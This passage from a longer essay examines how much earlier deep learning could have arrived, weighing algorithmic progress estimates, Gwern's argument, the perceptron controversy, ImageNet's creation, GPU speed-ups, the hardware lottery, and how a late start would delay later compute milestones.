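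The best-known estimate for language models is much larger. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared hundreds of published models and concluded that new methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If that gain applied to machines of every size, someone with modern methods could have trained a much more capable model on a very old computer than the methods of the time allowed.

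Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without certain improvements. Most saved less than half of the compute. The improvements also overlapped, so combining them gave a 7.9-fold gain instead of the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate gains. Including other researchers' estimates for improvements the team could not test raised the total to 76-fold, about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

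The missing gains seem to appear only in large training runs. Gundlach's team compared the LSTM, a 1990s design that reads text one word at a time, with the transformer, the design used in GPT-2. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and it can process a whole passage at once. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest standard of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If the trend continued, the gap would be about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels.

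Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to the compute levels of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012. They attributed 72% of it, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer. Ho and colleagues had put the transformer's share at about 20%.

The direction of the result is more reliable than the figures for 2023, which are extrapolated a long way from small models. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, about a fiftieth as many as GPT-2. Researchers have also spent far more effort learning to scale up transformers than LSTMs, and Gundlach's team says that better settings might make the LSTM look less inefficient.

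If it is right, modern methods would have helped least on old machines. For models trained with about 10¹⁶ operations, the team estimates that a decade of better methods may have produced only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware gain it assumes for ten years of Moore's law. Even 10¹⁶ operations would have taken the 1989 Sun workstation more than a thousand years.

At BlueGene/L's scale, the choice of method mattered a great deal. The LSTM already existed in 2005, so a team could in principle have used it instead of the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that transformers are 20 to 50 times as efficient at about 10¹⁹ operations. At that ratio, a 138-day run would become 8 to 19 years for an LSTM of GPT-2's quality, and the true gap at GPT-2's size is probably wider. GPT-2 was therefore physically possible in 2005 only for someone who had thought of something like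 the transformer.

### Gwern's argument

A researcher in 2005 had two reasons not to make that discovery: large trials were expensive, and small ones would have hidden most of the transformer's advantage. Gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, builds a general argument from difficulties like these. He wants to know why nearly everyone, including himself, dismissed connectionism, the attempt to build intelligence from networks of simple units. His argument runs roughly as follows:

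1. With the right techniques, researchers could have built impressive prototypes on existing supercomputers years earlier, and those prototypes would have justified more investment.
2. But people could find the right techniques only by running many prototypes that failed. They aren't clever enough to work everything out in advance, or to prove that an idea is good without running it.
3. Supercomputers were too expensive for a long series of failures, so the search had to wait until trials cost almost nothing.
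4. While computers are weak and data are scarce, researchers get better results by building their own knowledge of a problem into a program. General methods that learn from data therefore look worst in the early years.
5. Poor results keep funding away, and lack of funding keeps the results poor. This continues until hardware is so cheap that one GPU is enough to set records.

Gwern concludes that there is "no alternate history where connectionism somehow wins the day in the 1970s". He says that if Marvin Minsky had not criticised early neural networks, someone else would have, and that inventing backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference because no networks were large enough to make much use of it.

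His conclusion about the 1970s is almost certainly right, because computers were too slow for any amount of funding or foresight to make up the difference. The CDC 7600, the fastest computer of 1970, performed about ten million operations a second in practice. It would have needed nearly 1,500 years to train AlexNet, or 34 years with the methods of 2019.

The rest of the argument matters more for the 1990s and 2000s, when hardware was less of a limit. Karpathy found that the Vision Transformer did worse than a network with more knowledge about images built in, which supports the claim that general methods look bad when computers are weak. He also gained little from ReLU, which supports the claim that small trials can hide a good idea.

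Some later methods, however, helped even in small experiments. Dropout and training on shifted images improved results at the size of the 1989 network, so a patient researcher could have discovered their value on a workstation. The transformer also did better than the LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' smallest comparison. A small trial would have understated the transformer's promise but still made it look like the better design.

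Gwern's weakest claim is that nobody would have paid for the failures. He gives no examples of researchers who asked for supercomputer time and didn't get it. Governments sometimes pay for expensive research with uncertain results, and a sponsor in 2005 would not have needed to buy all of BlueGene/L, because one hundredth of the machine could have trained about 50 networks of AlexNet's size in a year.

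The argument also allows for a fairly large change in the date. If the date depends entirely on when trials become cheap enough, and prices halve every 20 months, a single sponsor willing to pay ten times as much for each trial can start about five and a half years sooner. That sponsor would still have to believe in neural networks before results justified it, which Gwern thinks few people could do.

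### The perceptron controversy

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt began building perceptrons, networks whose neurons output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such networks could not do. The most famous explanation for the neglect of neural networks is that this book persuaded researchers to abandon them. If so, deep learning might have come much earlier without it.

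The usual example is a task called "exclusive or", in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single neuron with weights a and b and threshold t can't do this. It must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative. It must output 1 for each input alone, so a and b must each be greater than t. Then a + b is also greater than t, so the neuron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

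Two layers solve the problem. One neuron detects that at least one input is 1, another detects that both are, and a third outputs 1 when only the "at least one" neuron is on. But such a network was hard to train in the 1960s, because nobody had a good way to adjust the weights in the earlier layer.

In The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert says that people took the book he wrote with Minsky as proof that neural networks were dead, when the two had "really demonstrated something much less". They had found serious limits on single-layer networks, and he admits the book misleadingly suggested that such networks were central to the whole approach.

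Yuxi Liu's *The perceptron controversy* argues that work on neural networks died out in the 1960s because researchers had no way to make the networks larger, and revived in the 1980s when backpropagation gave them one. Liu agrees with Gwern that the book *Perceptrons* made little difference, but blames the lack of a method more than Gwern does.

That method could have come much sooner. Liu, in *backstory of backpropagation*, shows that engineers working on control theory in the 1950s already used nearly the same calculation. To steer a vehicle well, they needed to know how a small change at each moment would affect the final result. They started at the end and worked backwards:

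effect of a change now = effect of a change at the next step × effect of a change now on the next step

This is essentially backpropagation, with layers in a network instead of moments in time. Even so, Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method only in 1970, in an unpublished master's thesis in Finnish. Paul Werbos developed it independently in 1971 but couldn't get it published until about 1982. Rumelhart rediscovered it in 1982, four years before the paper that made it popular.

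Liu finds it puzzling that the first generation of neural network researchers missed backpropagation, and thinks the most likely explanation is bad luck. Liu's next most likely explanation is that they believed real neurons either fire or don't, so they gave their artificial ones a threshold and outputs of 0 or 1. With a threshold, a small change in a weight usually doesn't change the output, so backpropagation can't be used to work out which way to adjust the weight.

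Researchers also worried that training by small adjustments would get stuck at settings that no small change could improve, even though much better settings existed. Liu points out that with cheap computing and data, they would have discovered that this rarely matters in large networks. The history supports Gwern here, because the worry was reasonable and only large experiments could have removed it.

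Rosenblatt's 1962 book is further evidence that ideas were not scarce. Liu finds that it describes networks with feedback, networks that combine pictures with sound, and residual connections, which let a signal skip a layer. Residual connections became important only in 2015, when other researchers reinvented them for much deeper networks. Rosenblatt's machine had 400 light sensors. He wired its first layer at random and trained only the second, so he could not find out what a deep network could do.

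An earlier start might still have helped somewhat. Raschka's *Machine Learning FAQ* explains that even after researchers had backpropagation, they found no benefit from using more than one to three hidden layers. The cause was the vanishing gradient. Backpropagation multiplies the effects of successive layers, and in a common type of neuron each factor is at most a quarter, ignoring the weights. After eight layers the signal could be 65,000 times weaker, so the early layers hardly learned. If backpropagation had arrived in the 1960s, researchers might have solved this problem before fast hardware appeared. But their networks would have been so small that they had little reason to add more layers.

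Readers of Liu's essay argued about whether useful neural networks were feasible in the 1960s and 1970s. One reader estimated that it took about 2 × 10¹³ operations to train TD-Gammon, an early-1990s program that learned to play backgammon very well with a small network. The reader also estimated that $10,000 of 1970 hardware could have done this in about a day, at a price of one dollar for a million operations a second.

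That price is far too low. The CDC 7600 cost about $5 million, or roughly $1 for every two operations per second. At that rate, $10,000 of hardware would have taken about 32 years to train TD-Gammon. A whole CDC 7600 could have done it in about 23 days, so the program was physically possible in 1970, but nobody would have lent the machine for backgammon.

The same participant suggested building special hardware instead. In 1962 the Stanford Research Institute had made a learning machine, MINOS II, that used a grid of magnetic cores. Such cores could operate about 10,000 times a second. A machine that adjusted 10,000 weights at that speed would have trained TD-Gammon in about two days. This seems possible, but nobody had designed the circuits for backpropagation, and a machine wired for one network would have made it hard to experiment with others.

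A computer engineer in the discussion objected that early computers succeeded by using as little hardware as possible. A small program can reuse the same few circuits for different tasks, such as payroll. A neural network has to use every weight each time it produces an output, which requires a lot of fast memory. The engineer added that backgammon was not a useful application, and that an earlier digit reader would only have saved the post office a little money, since other methods could already read printed characters.

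### Would a demonstration have brought the money forward?

The engineer's objection is about demand as much as hardware. Dynomight argues that demand would have been there if people had known what neural networks could do. Suppose civilisation collapses and our descendants rebuild the technology of 2005. They remember only that a statistical model trained on a huge amount of text, using about 10²¹ operations, can write usefully. Dynomight thinks they would work out the method and build language models sooner than we did.

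On this view, people in 2005 mainly lacked confidence that the effort would pay off. Dynomight compares language models with the moon landing. In 1961 the US government knew the physics, understood what a spacecraft had to do and was sure success would be impressive, so it could commit money to a distant goal. Nobody in 2000 knew how to improve language models much, what a good one would cost or how useful it would be. So progress came in small steps, and each promising result attracted a few more people and a little more money.

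A working demonstration removes that uncertainty for everyone at once. Gwern agrees that successful prototypes would have justified the investment, but the two differ on whether anyone could have built one before hardware became cheap.

The 1989 digit network worked, and its successors read cheques for banks, but it didn't persuade most researchers to switch methods. AlexNet was more persuasive because it beat the specialists' best methods on a problem they cared about, whereas the digit network had done well at a narrow task that other methods also handled reasonably well.

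A demonstration as persuasive as AlexNet would have needed a large set of labelled photographs, a small share of a supercomputer and a team that believed in neural networks. All three could have been obtained in 2005. It is less clear that anyone was likely to bring them together, because collecting the photographs would have made sense only to someone who already expected large data sets to matter.

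We can estimate how much this lack of knowledge delayed language models. If GPT-2's final training run would have cost $22 million in 2005 and prices halved every 20 months, the run would have cost $1 million by about 2013. A sponsor with $1 million and full knowledge of the method could then have had GPT-2 about six years before OpenAI announced it. With only the hint in Dynomight's thought experiment, the sponsor would also have had to pay for the search for the method, and would have gained less time.

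Karpathy has also asked what could have made AlexNet happen ten years earlier, and found it hard to name a single thing. He gives most of the credit to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and who built the image search and online labour market that ImageNet's creators relied on. Most of these engineers were not working on neural networks, so even a sponsor who believed in deep learning in 2002 would have had to wait for much of their work or pay for a substitute.

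## Precursors, rivals and graphics processors: how long the delay might have been

AlexNet depended on more than a million labelled photographs, graphics chips that did the arithmetic cheaply, and a team willing to train a large neural network. We can estimate how much each one mattered by imagining history without it. Without the team or the photographs, deep learning would probably have arrived one to four years later. Without graphics chips, the delay might have been two to six years, and at most about eight and a half.

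### Without the team behind AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. The smallest change to history would be for them to skip the 2012 contest. Other researchers already had most of the ingredients, as accounts by Dean and by Sevilla and colleagues show.

| Year | Researchers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung | Ran a neural network nearly 20 times faster on a GPU |
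| 2005 | Steinkraus, Buck and Simard | Explained how GPUs could help with large-scale machine learning |
| 2006 | Chellapilla, Puri and Simard | Trained convolutional networks on a GPU to process documents |
| 2009 | Raina, Madhavan and Ng | Trained a network with 100 million weights on GPUs |
| 2009 | Hinton's group | Trained a speech recognition network on GPUs |
| 2010 | Mikolov and colleagues | Beat all competing methods on a language test that used the *Wall Street Journal* |
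| 2010–2011 | Cireşan, Schmidhuber and colleagues | Set records for reading handwritten digits |
| 2011 | Cireşan, Schmidhuber and colleagues | Beat every traditional method in a traffic sign contest |
| 2012 | Google | Trained a very large network on ordinary processors |

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so it can recognise a shape wherever it appears. LeCun's digit readers and AlexNet were convolutional networks, as were those built by Cireşan and Schmidhuber's group, probably Toronto's closest rival in image recognition. But that group had worked on simpler pictures and would have needed a much larger network to do well on ImageNet.

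ImageNet ran once a year, so if the Toronto team had stayed away in 2012, the next chance for a deep network to win would have been 2013. It could easily have taken longer. Nobody had entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, and specialists in image recognition had paid little attention to the smaller contests. Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, later wrote that most of these specialists saw the neural network as a "dusty artifact". The many deep networks entered in 2013 don't help us much in estimating the delay, because their designers had seen AlexNet win.

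Very little technical knowledge was missing by then. Leech and colleagues cite Arora and Zhang, who calculated how much more information a researcher who knew the best methods of 2011 would need to train a network with 95% accuracy on ImageNet, well above AlexNet's accuracy. The instructions fit into 1,032 bits, or about 129 characters of text, though even instructions this short can take years to find. They include two later inventions, residual connections and batch normalisation, the second of which keeps the signals inside a network within a standard range during training.

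Beliefs may have been a bigger obstacle. Leech and colleagues describe a widespread view that large networks were bound to memorise their training examples and then fail on new ones. This view came from misapplying a statistical theory, and it kept researchers working with small models. Someone had to ignore it, and judging by the table, at least half a dozen groups were already doing so.

A delay of one to three years therefore seems reasonable for image recognition. The delay would have been shorter for deep learning as a whole, because speech laboratories had started adopting it before AlexNet and would have continued. Companies would also have had a reason to invest. Google was already training large networks of its own before it paid $44 million for the Toronto team's company, within months of the contest.

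Removing Hinton from history is a much bigger change. He helped to popularise backpropagation in 1986, LeCun worked with him for a year before building the digit readers, and his group did the 2009 speech work. Without him, deep learning might have come considerably later, but we would have to guess at 25 years of other people's decisions. Haggstrom's puzzle about the two groups of mathematicians also applies. Removing the Toronto group might have delayed deep learning by a year or two, because Cireşan's group was close behind. Removing Cireşan's group alone might have caused no delay, but removing both could have delayed it by several years.

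### Without ImageNet

Understanding AI describes how Li made ImageNet. As a doctoral student she had built a smaller collection, Caltech 101, with 9,000 pictures in 101 categories. She found candidate pictures with Google's image search and checked them herself over a few months. Her programs did better when trained on larger and more varied collections, so when she moved to Princeton in 2007 she decided to build a far larger one. She had read an estimate that the average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object.

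For her categories, Li started with WordNet, a database of 140,000 words. She removed verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns like "truth", which left about 22,000 kinds of object. She then planned to use image search again to collect candidate pictures, and to pay Princeton undergraduates to check them. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years.

Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online service that pays people around the world for small tasks, had opened a couple of years earlier. Li's team used it to finish in two years, with three people checking each of the 14 million photographs. The project used nearly all of the laboratory's money. When the dataset was ready in 2009, the main computer vision conference gave it only a poster session, and Li started the yearly contest to attract more interest.

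ImageNet could hardly have been built much earlier, because it needed a web full of photographs, a search engine to find them and a cheap way to hire thousands of people. Understanding AI points out that even if LeCun had built a powerful enough computer in the early 1990s, he would not have had enough pictures to train a network of AlexNet's size.

But Mechanical Turk may have been less essential than this history suggests. The contest used only about 1.4 million photographs, a tenth of the collection, and AlexNet's main entry learned from those alone. At the pace Li and Deng expected from their students, checking a tenth of the photographs would have taken just under two years. Each photograph would have cost more to check, but a smaller project could have supported the same contest at about the same time.

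Li would have been harder to replace. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far", and by her account people in the field did not believe in data. Some people outside it did, as Google showed in 2006 by publishing statistics on a trillion words of web text. But most vision researchers had little reason to spend two years and most of their budget on photographs that their methods might not be able to use.

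The ImageNet contest had already run twice before AlexNet, so ImageNet could have appeared up to two years later without delaying the 2012 result. The Toronto team needed less than a week for the final training run, though it would have had less time for trials. If Li had never started ImageNet, someone might have begun a similar collection after Cireşan's group won its contests in 2011. Two years of labelling would have led to a first contest in about 2014. Since that contest could have come earlier or later, losing ImageNet might have delayed deep learning in image recognition by one to four years.

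Speech recognition didn't need ImageNet because it had its own recordings. Google's 2012 network learned without labels from random frames of YouTube videos, and some of its neurons came to respond to faces or cats. The result was striking, but it gave other researchers no score to compare with their own. Without a contest like ImageNet, deep learning might have improved just as fast for a while but persuaded people more slowly.

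### How much faster were GPUs?

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, explains why a chip with many slow processing units, or cores, can do more arithmetic than one with a few fast ones. Power consumption rises roughly with the square of a core's speed, so a core that runs four times as fast uses about 16 times the power. The same power could run 16 of the slower cores, which together would do four times as much work as the fast one. The slow cores can also be simpler, which saves more power. Using many slow cores only helps if the work divides into many independent pieces, as it does in a neural network.

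How large the advantage was in practice is less clear. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, report that GPUs made deep learning 5 to 15 times faster at first and more than 35 times faster by 2012. We can convert these speed-ups into years by asking how long ordinary progress in computing would have taken to provide them:

years = log₂(speed-up) × 20 months ÷ 12

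Training compute doubled every 20 months before 2010. At that rate, a 35-fold speed-up is about 5.1 doublings, or eight and a half years of growth.

| Estimate of the GPU speed-up | Factor | Years of the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, at first | 5–15 | 4–6.5 |
| Oh and Jung, 2004 | Nearly 20 | About 7 |
| Thompson and colleagues, by 2012 | Over 35 | Over 8.5 |
| Raina and colleagues' best result | 72.6 | 10 |
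| Understanding AI, for AlexNet | "Hundreds" (200 used here) | 13 |

A review from the time, *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), gives a speedup of one or two orders of magnitude, or a delay of 5.5 to 11 years. The estimates differ partly because some algorithms suit GPUs better than others. They must also depend on which ordinary processor (CPU) the researchers used and how well they had written its code. The figure of "hundreds" for AlexNet is the hardest to reconcile with the rest, and Understanding AI doesn't give the measurement behind it.

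This calculation supports "a decade early" better than most. At the 24-month doubling time often quoted for computer chips, even the 35-fold speed-up equals just over ten years of chip progress. But it assumes that without GPUs, researchers would have kept the same budgets, trained the same network and waited for CPUs to catch up.

### Why the true delay would have been shorter

Researchers could have used many CPUs instead of GPUs. AlexNet's final training run took two GPUs five to six days, or about 11 GPU-days. If one GPU did the work of 35 CPUs, a single CPU would have needed just over a year, and 70 could have finished in the same time as the two GPUs if they had divided the work perfectly.

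Dividing the training of one network among many machines was difficult, because the standard procedure adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples and cannot start on the next batch until that is done. Google built a system called DistBelief to deal with this problem. According to Dean, it let researchers train a network about a hundred times larger than any before. That network learned to recognise cats in 2012, the year of AlexNet's win.

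Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, reports that Google's network ran on 16,000 CPU cores, and that a year later other researchers did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. By that comparison, each GPU replaced about 4,000 cores, far more than any speed-up in the table. Google's system probably wasted much of its computing power while its machines exchanged results, though the two teams may also have trained for different lengths of time. CPUs could therefore have replaced GPUs, but few universities could have afforded enough of them.

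A larger budget would also have shortened the wait. A group spending ten times as much as Toronto would have needed CPU computing to become only 3.5 times cheaper, which takes three years at the earlier rate. A group spending 35 times as much would not have had to wait. AlexNet's budget was so small that a modest grant could have covered much of the difference.

A smaller deep network, trained without GPUs, might even have won the 2012 contest. Thompson and colleagues compared many image networks and found that the computing power needed grew with about the ninth power of performance. By that rule, halving the error takes roughly 500 times as much computing, while using 35 times less computing raises the error by only about half. AlexNet's error would have risen from 16.4% to about 24%, still below the runner-up's 26.2%.

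This calculation is rough, since most of the networks behind the rule came after AlexNet and used better methods. When Thompson and colleagues measured computing by the hardware used in training, the exponent was about 14, which would give an error of 21%. An exponent of 7, the low end of their uncertainty range for the first measure, would give an error of 27%, and the network would have lost. A win by two to five points would also have been much less persuasive than AlexNet's win by almost ten. Without GPUs, the first victory might have come on time, with the rush into deep learning following some years later.

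All of this concerns the final training run. Researchers also need cheap computing to try out ideas, as Gwern argues, and a group whose trials take 35 times as long will learn more slowly. Thompson and colleagues quote researchers who complained in 2009 that training was so slow they had to use smaller models or fewer examples. Slower experiments bring the likely delay closer to the ceiling. A delay of two to six years seems a fair estimate for a world without GPUs, with the low end most likely if a company like Google had taken the lead.

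### Without CUDA, or without video games

Losing Nvidia's CUDA software would have mattered less than losing the chips. Oh and Jung got their speed-up two years before Nvidia announced CUDA, and Chellapilla and colleagues presented their GPU-trained networks in October 2006, shortly before its release. GPUs were awkward to program then because they were not designed to run general-purpose code. CUDA made programming them much easier, and both the 2009 speech network and AlexNet relied on it.

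Nvidia could have given up on CUDA. Understanding AI reports that investors were dismayed by its cost, and Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70% by the end of 2008. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, had launched it with scientific computing in mind, not neural networks. If he had cancelled it in 2009, researchers would have had to go back to older programming methods or wait for a competitor's software. That might have delayed deep learning by a year or two, though there is little evidence to go on.

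A world without video games is harder to imagine. Games provided a mass market for chips that do many calculations at once. Hooker lists several earlier attempts to build such chips for research, in the 1980s and 1990s, that failed without one. The Connection Machine of 1985 had many processors working in parallel, but its maker went bankrupt after losing its military research funding. Chips made for neural networks in the 1990s also disappeared quickly. A new generation of chips now takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so a company needs many customers to recover the cost.

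Someone might still have built highly parallel chips for film animation or scientific computing, because such chips save power whether or not they are used for games. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers help create a market for new kinds of chip by writing software for them early. But a researcher in 2005 who wanted a neural network chip had no success like AlexNet to show investors. Google built its own AI chips only after deep learning had succeeded. Without games, the first convincing demonstration would probably have had to run on CPUs, and the specialised chips would have followed.

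### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for decades. CPUs fetch data from memory through a narrow channel, which makes them slow at multiplying large matrices. Most of the pieces of deep learning existed by 1989, and she attributes the long wait after that largely to unsuitable hardware.

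The available software also suited other methods better than neural networks. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually had to learn the programming languages LISP or Prolog, which worked well for programs based on logical rules. Writing a neural network in either was cumbersome, and researchers had no convenient alternative until Matlab's neural network tools appeared in 1992. Software designed for training neural networks became common only in the 2000s.

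Hooker compares these networks with Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a programmable computer. Nobody could make its parts precisely enough, and other people had to rediscover his ideas a century later. On this view, the success of GPUs was a lucky accident that ended a long delay. Deep learning could then be early compared with a world without video games, and decades late compared with one where companies had built suitable chips in the 1980s. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) argues more generally that the hardware lottery speeds up ideas that fit the hardware and holds back those that don't.

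Hooker overstates the case when she writes that training networks of many layers on CPUs simply wasn't possible. CPUs were a serious handicap, but LeCun had a seven-layer network in 1998, and Google used CPUs for its giant network of 2012. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, because there are so few cases to learn from.

Leech and colleagues call hardware "obviously an incomplete explanation" for the 2012 breakthrough, since it also needed many improvements in method. Researchers had shown how to train support vector machines on GPUs by 2008, so if GPUs alone explained the breakthrough, these older methods should have benefited too. But they made only slow progress in the first two ImageNet contests. GPUs may still suit neural networks better, but neural networks also seem to gain more from extra computing.

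### Would another method have done as well?

The statistician David Donoho doubts that deep learning was essential. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he argues that AI advanced quickly because researchers began to share data and code freely and to compete on public tests. He thinks other methods would have filled deep learning's role if it had not taken off in 2012. If he is right, the milestones might have come only slightly later without deep learning.

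He makes two main arguments. The first is that companies spent billions of dollars on deep learning after 2012, and other methods would also have improved with that much money and talent. He points out that, over several decades, public contests had already brought programs from poor to human-level performance on faces, fingerprints, voices and other data without deep learning. The second is that AlexNet was not the only design that could have won in 2012. He cites a later system that beats AlexNet on the same photographs and says that if someone had entered it then, the investment might have gone to systems based on it instead.

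That system is a weak example of a rival. In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019), Zarka, Thiry and colleagues replaced most of what AlexNet learns with a scattering transform, a fixed mathematical procedure that makes a program less sensitive to small shifts and distortions in a picture. With a classifier like AlexNet's, the transform alone included the correct category among its five guesses 65.3% of the time. Older methods had reached 74.3% on this measure by 2011, and the version of AlexNet used for comparison reached 79.1%.

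Zarka and colleagues' system overtook AlexNet only when they added a dictionary, a large table of visual patterns that the system learned from the photographs. They trained the dictionary by gradient descent, the same kind of small repeated adjustment that AlexNet used, and kept ReLU, dropout and AlexNet's type of final layers. They call the result a deep convolutional network. Their work shows that a network can match AlexNet while learning much less. But it is still a neural network with several layers, so a win for it in 2012 would have been a win for something close to deep learning.

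Donoho's point about money is stronger, because no other method has received comparable investment since 2012, so the comparison is untested. But money can't explain deep learning's first success, since AlexNet came from three people with two gaming chips, at a time when most vision researchers were working on other methods. Leech and colleagues add that deep learning is so far one of the few methods that can make good use of the enormous amounts of data and computing in modern data centres.

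A promising rival could also have gone unnoticed because it runs badly on GPUs. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design meant to help programs recognise objects from different angles. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, which makes it hard to test at a large scale. Cases like this are a reason not to assume deep learning was the only possible route.

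Donoho is probably right that sharing sped up progress. The Toronto team's program for training on GPUs, cuda-convnet, was the industry standard for several years, according to *Dive into Deep Learning*. Other groups could start from working code instead of rebuilding AlexNet from a description. If the team had kept its program private, the 2012 result would have come on the same date, but the rest of the field would have taken longer to catch up.

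### How a late start affects later milestones

If deep learning had started ten years later, GPT-3 might have been delayed by less than ten years. Chips would have kept getting cheaper, because people would still have wanted faster computers and better games. Researchers starting late could have bought much more computing power for the same money than those who started in 2010.

This unused computing power would have been a larger version of the hardware overhang that Epoch AI suggests existed in the 2010s. An overhang grows until a method arrives that can exploit it. Users can then scale up the method quickly by buying more existing chips, without waiting for better ones.

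Suppose that compute doubles every 20 months before deep learning starts and every 6 months afterwards, close to the rates that Sevilla and colleagues found. That is 0.6 doublings a year before the start and 2 a year after it. If the start comes D years late, compute has risen by 0.6 × D doublings while everyone waited. In the original history it rose by 2 × D doublings over the same years. The late starters are therefore 1.4 × D doublings behind, which is 0.7 × D years of progress at the faster rate:

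delay to a later compute level = D × (1 − 6 ÷ 20) = 0.7 × D

If deep learning had started ten years late, it would therefore have reached each later level of compute seven years late. The factor of 0.7 is uncertain, and the extremes of Sevilla and colleagues' ranges for the two doubling times put it between about 0.5 and 0.9.

The delay shrinks further if budgets eventually stop growing. In the table below, deep learning starts in 2010 or 2020, and budgets grow about 16,000-fold over the next ten years, then stop growing. After that, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper.

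| Training compute relative to 2010 | Date with a 2010 start | Date with a 2020 start | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 times | 2013 | 2020 | 7 |
| 1,000 times | 2015 | 2022 | 7 |
| 1 million times | 2020 | 2027 | 7 |
| 8 million times | 2025 | mid-2028 | 3.5 |
| 67 million times | 2030 | 2030 | 0 |

By 2030 both histories have the same budget and the same chips, so the late start no longer affects compute. Real budgets have not yet reached that limit. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues thought budget caps might be one reason growth among the largest models had slowed, and mentioned a Google language model that may have cost $10 million in computing. Companies now spend far more, so the full 0.7 × D is the better guide to milestones reached so far.

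Late starters might also have doubled their compute more often than every six months, because a large overhang makes expansion easy. If they had doubled it every four months from 2020, they would have reached the million-fold level in late 2024, less than five years behind the original history. Growth that took ten years after a 2010 start would have taken under five, leaving researchers less time to study each generation of systems before the next arrived.

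Some of the calculation's other assumptions make the delay look too short. It assumes that chips improve on the same dates whether or not deep learning exists, but spending on deep learning has funded many of the improvements. Nobody would have built Google's first AI chip, for example, for a method that had not yet succeeded. Dean reports that the chip, which ran already trained networks, was 10 to 100 times better than the CPUs and GPUs of its time in speed and in work done per unit of power.

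The calculation also assumes that a given amount of compute produces the same results in both histories, but a field that starts late has had less time to improve its methods. Thompson and colleagues estimate that three years of improvements in methods raised performance on ImageNet about as much as a tenfold increase in computing power, equivalent to 1.1 doublings of compute a year. If those improvements come only after deep learning starts, the delay to a given level of performance rises from 0.7 × D to about 0.8 × D.

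GPUs need a separate calculation because removing them changes the price of computing. If deep learning had had to wait eight and a half years for CPUs to match the GPUs of 2012, no overhang of unused computing power would have built up. Researchers would have started with the same computing power as Toronto had and reached every later level eight and a half years late. If companies had then quickly designed chips as good as GPUs would have been by that time, they would have regained the missing factor of 35 and cut the delay to about six years.

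The table applies these results to the estimates for each cause. The delays to the start are judgements, apart from the ceiling for GPUs.

| What is missing | Delay to the start of deep learning | Delay to a later compute level |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto's entry in the 2012 contest | 1–3 years, for images | 1–2 years |
| ImageNet | 1–4 years, for images | 1–3 years |
| GPUs, with CPUs as a substitute | 2–6 years | 1.5–6 years |
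| GPUs, with no substitute | 8.5 years | 6–8.5 years |

We can't add these delays together. If the lack of GPUs had held deep learning back until 2017, ImageNet could have appeared several years late without causing any further delay. But where one cause could have substituted for another, losing both could have delayed deep learning by more than the two separate delays combined. Without GPUs, for example, much would have depended on companies rich enough to use thousands of CPUs.
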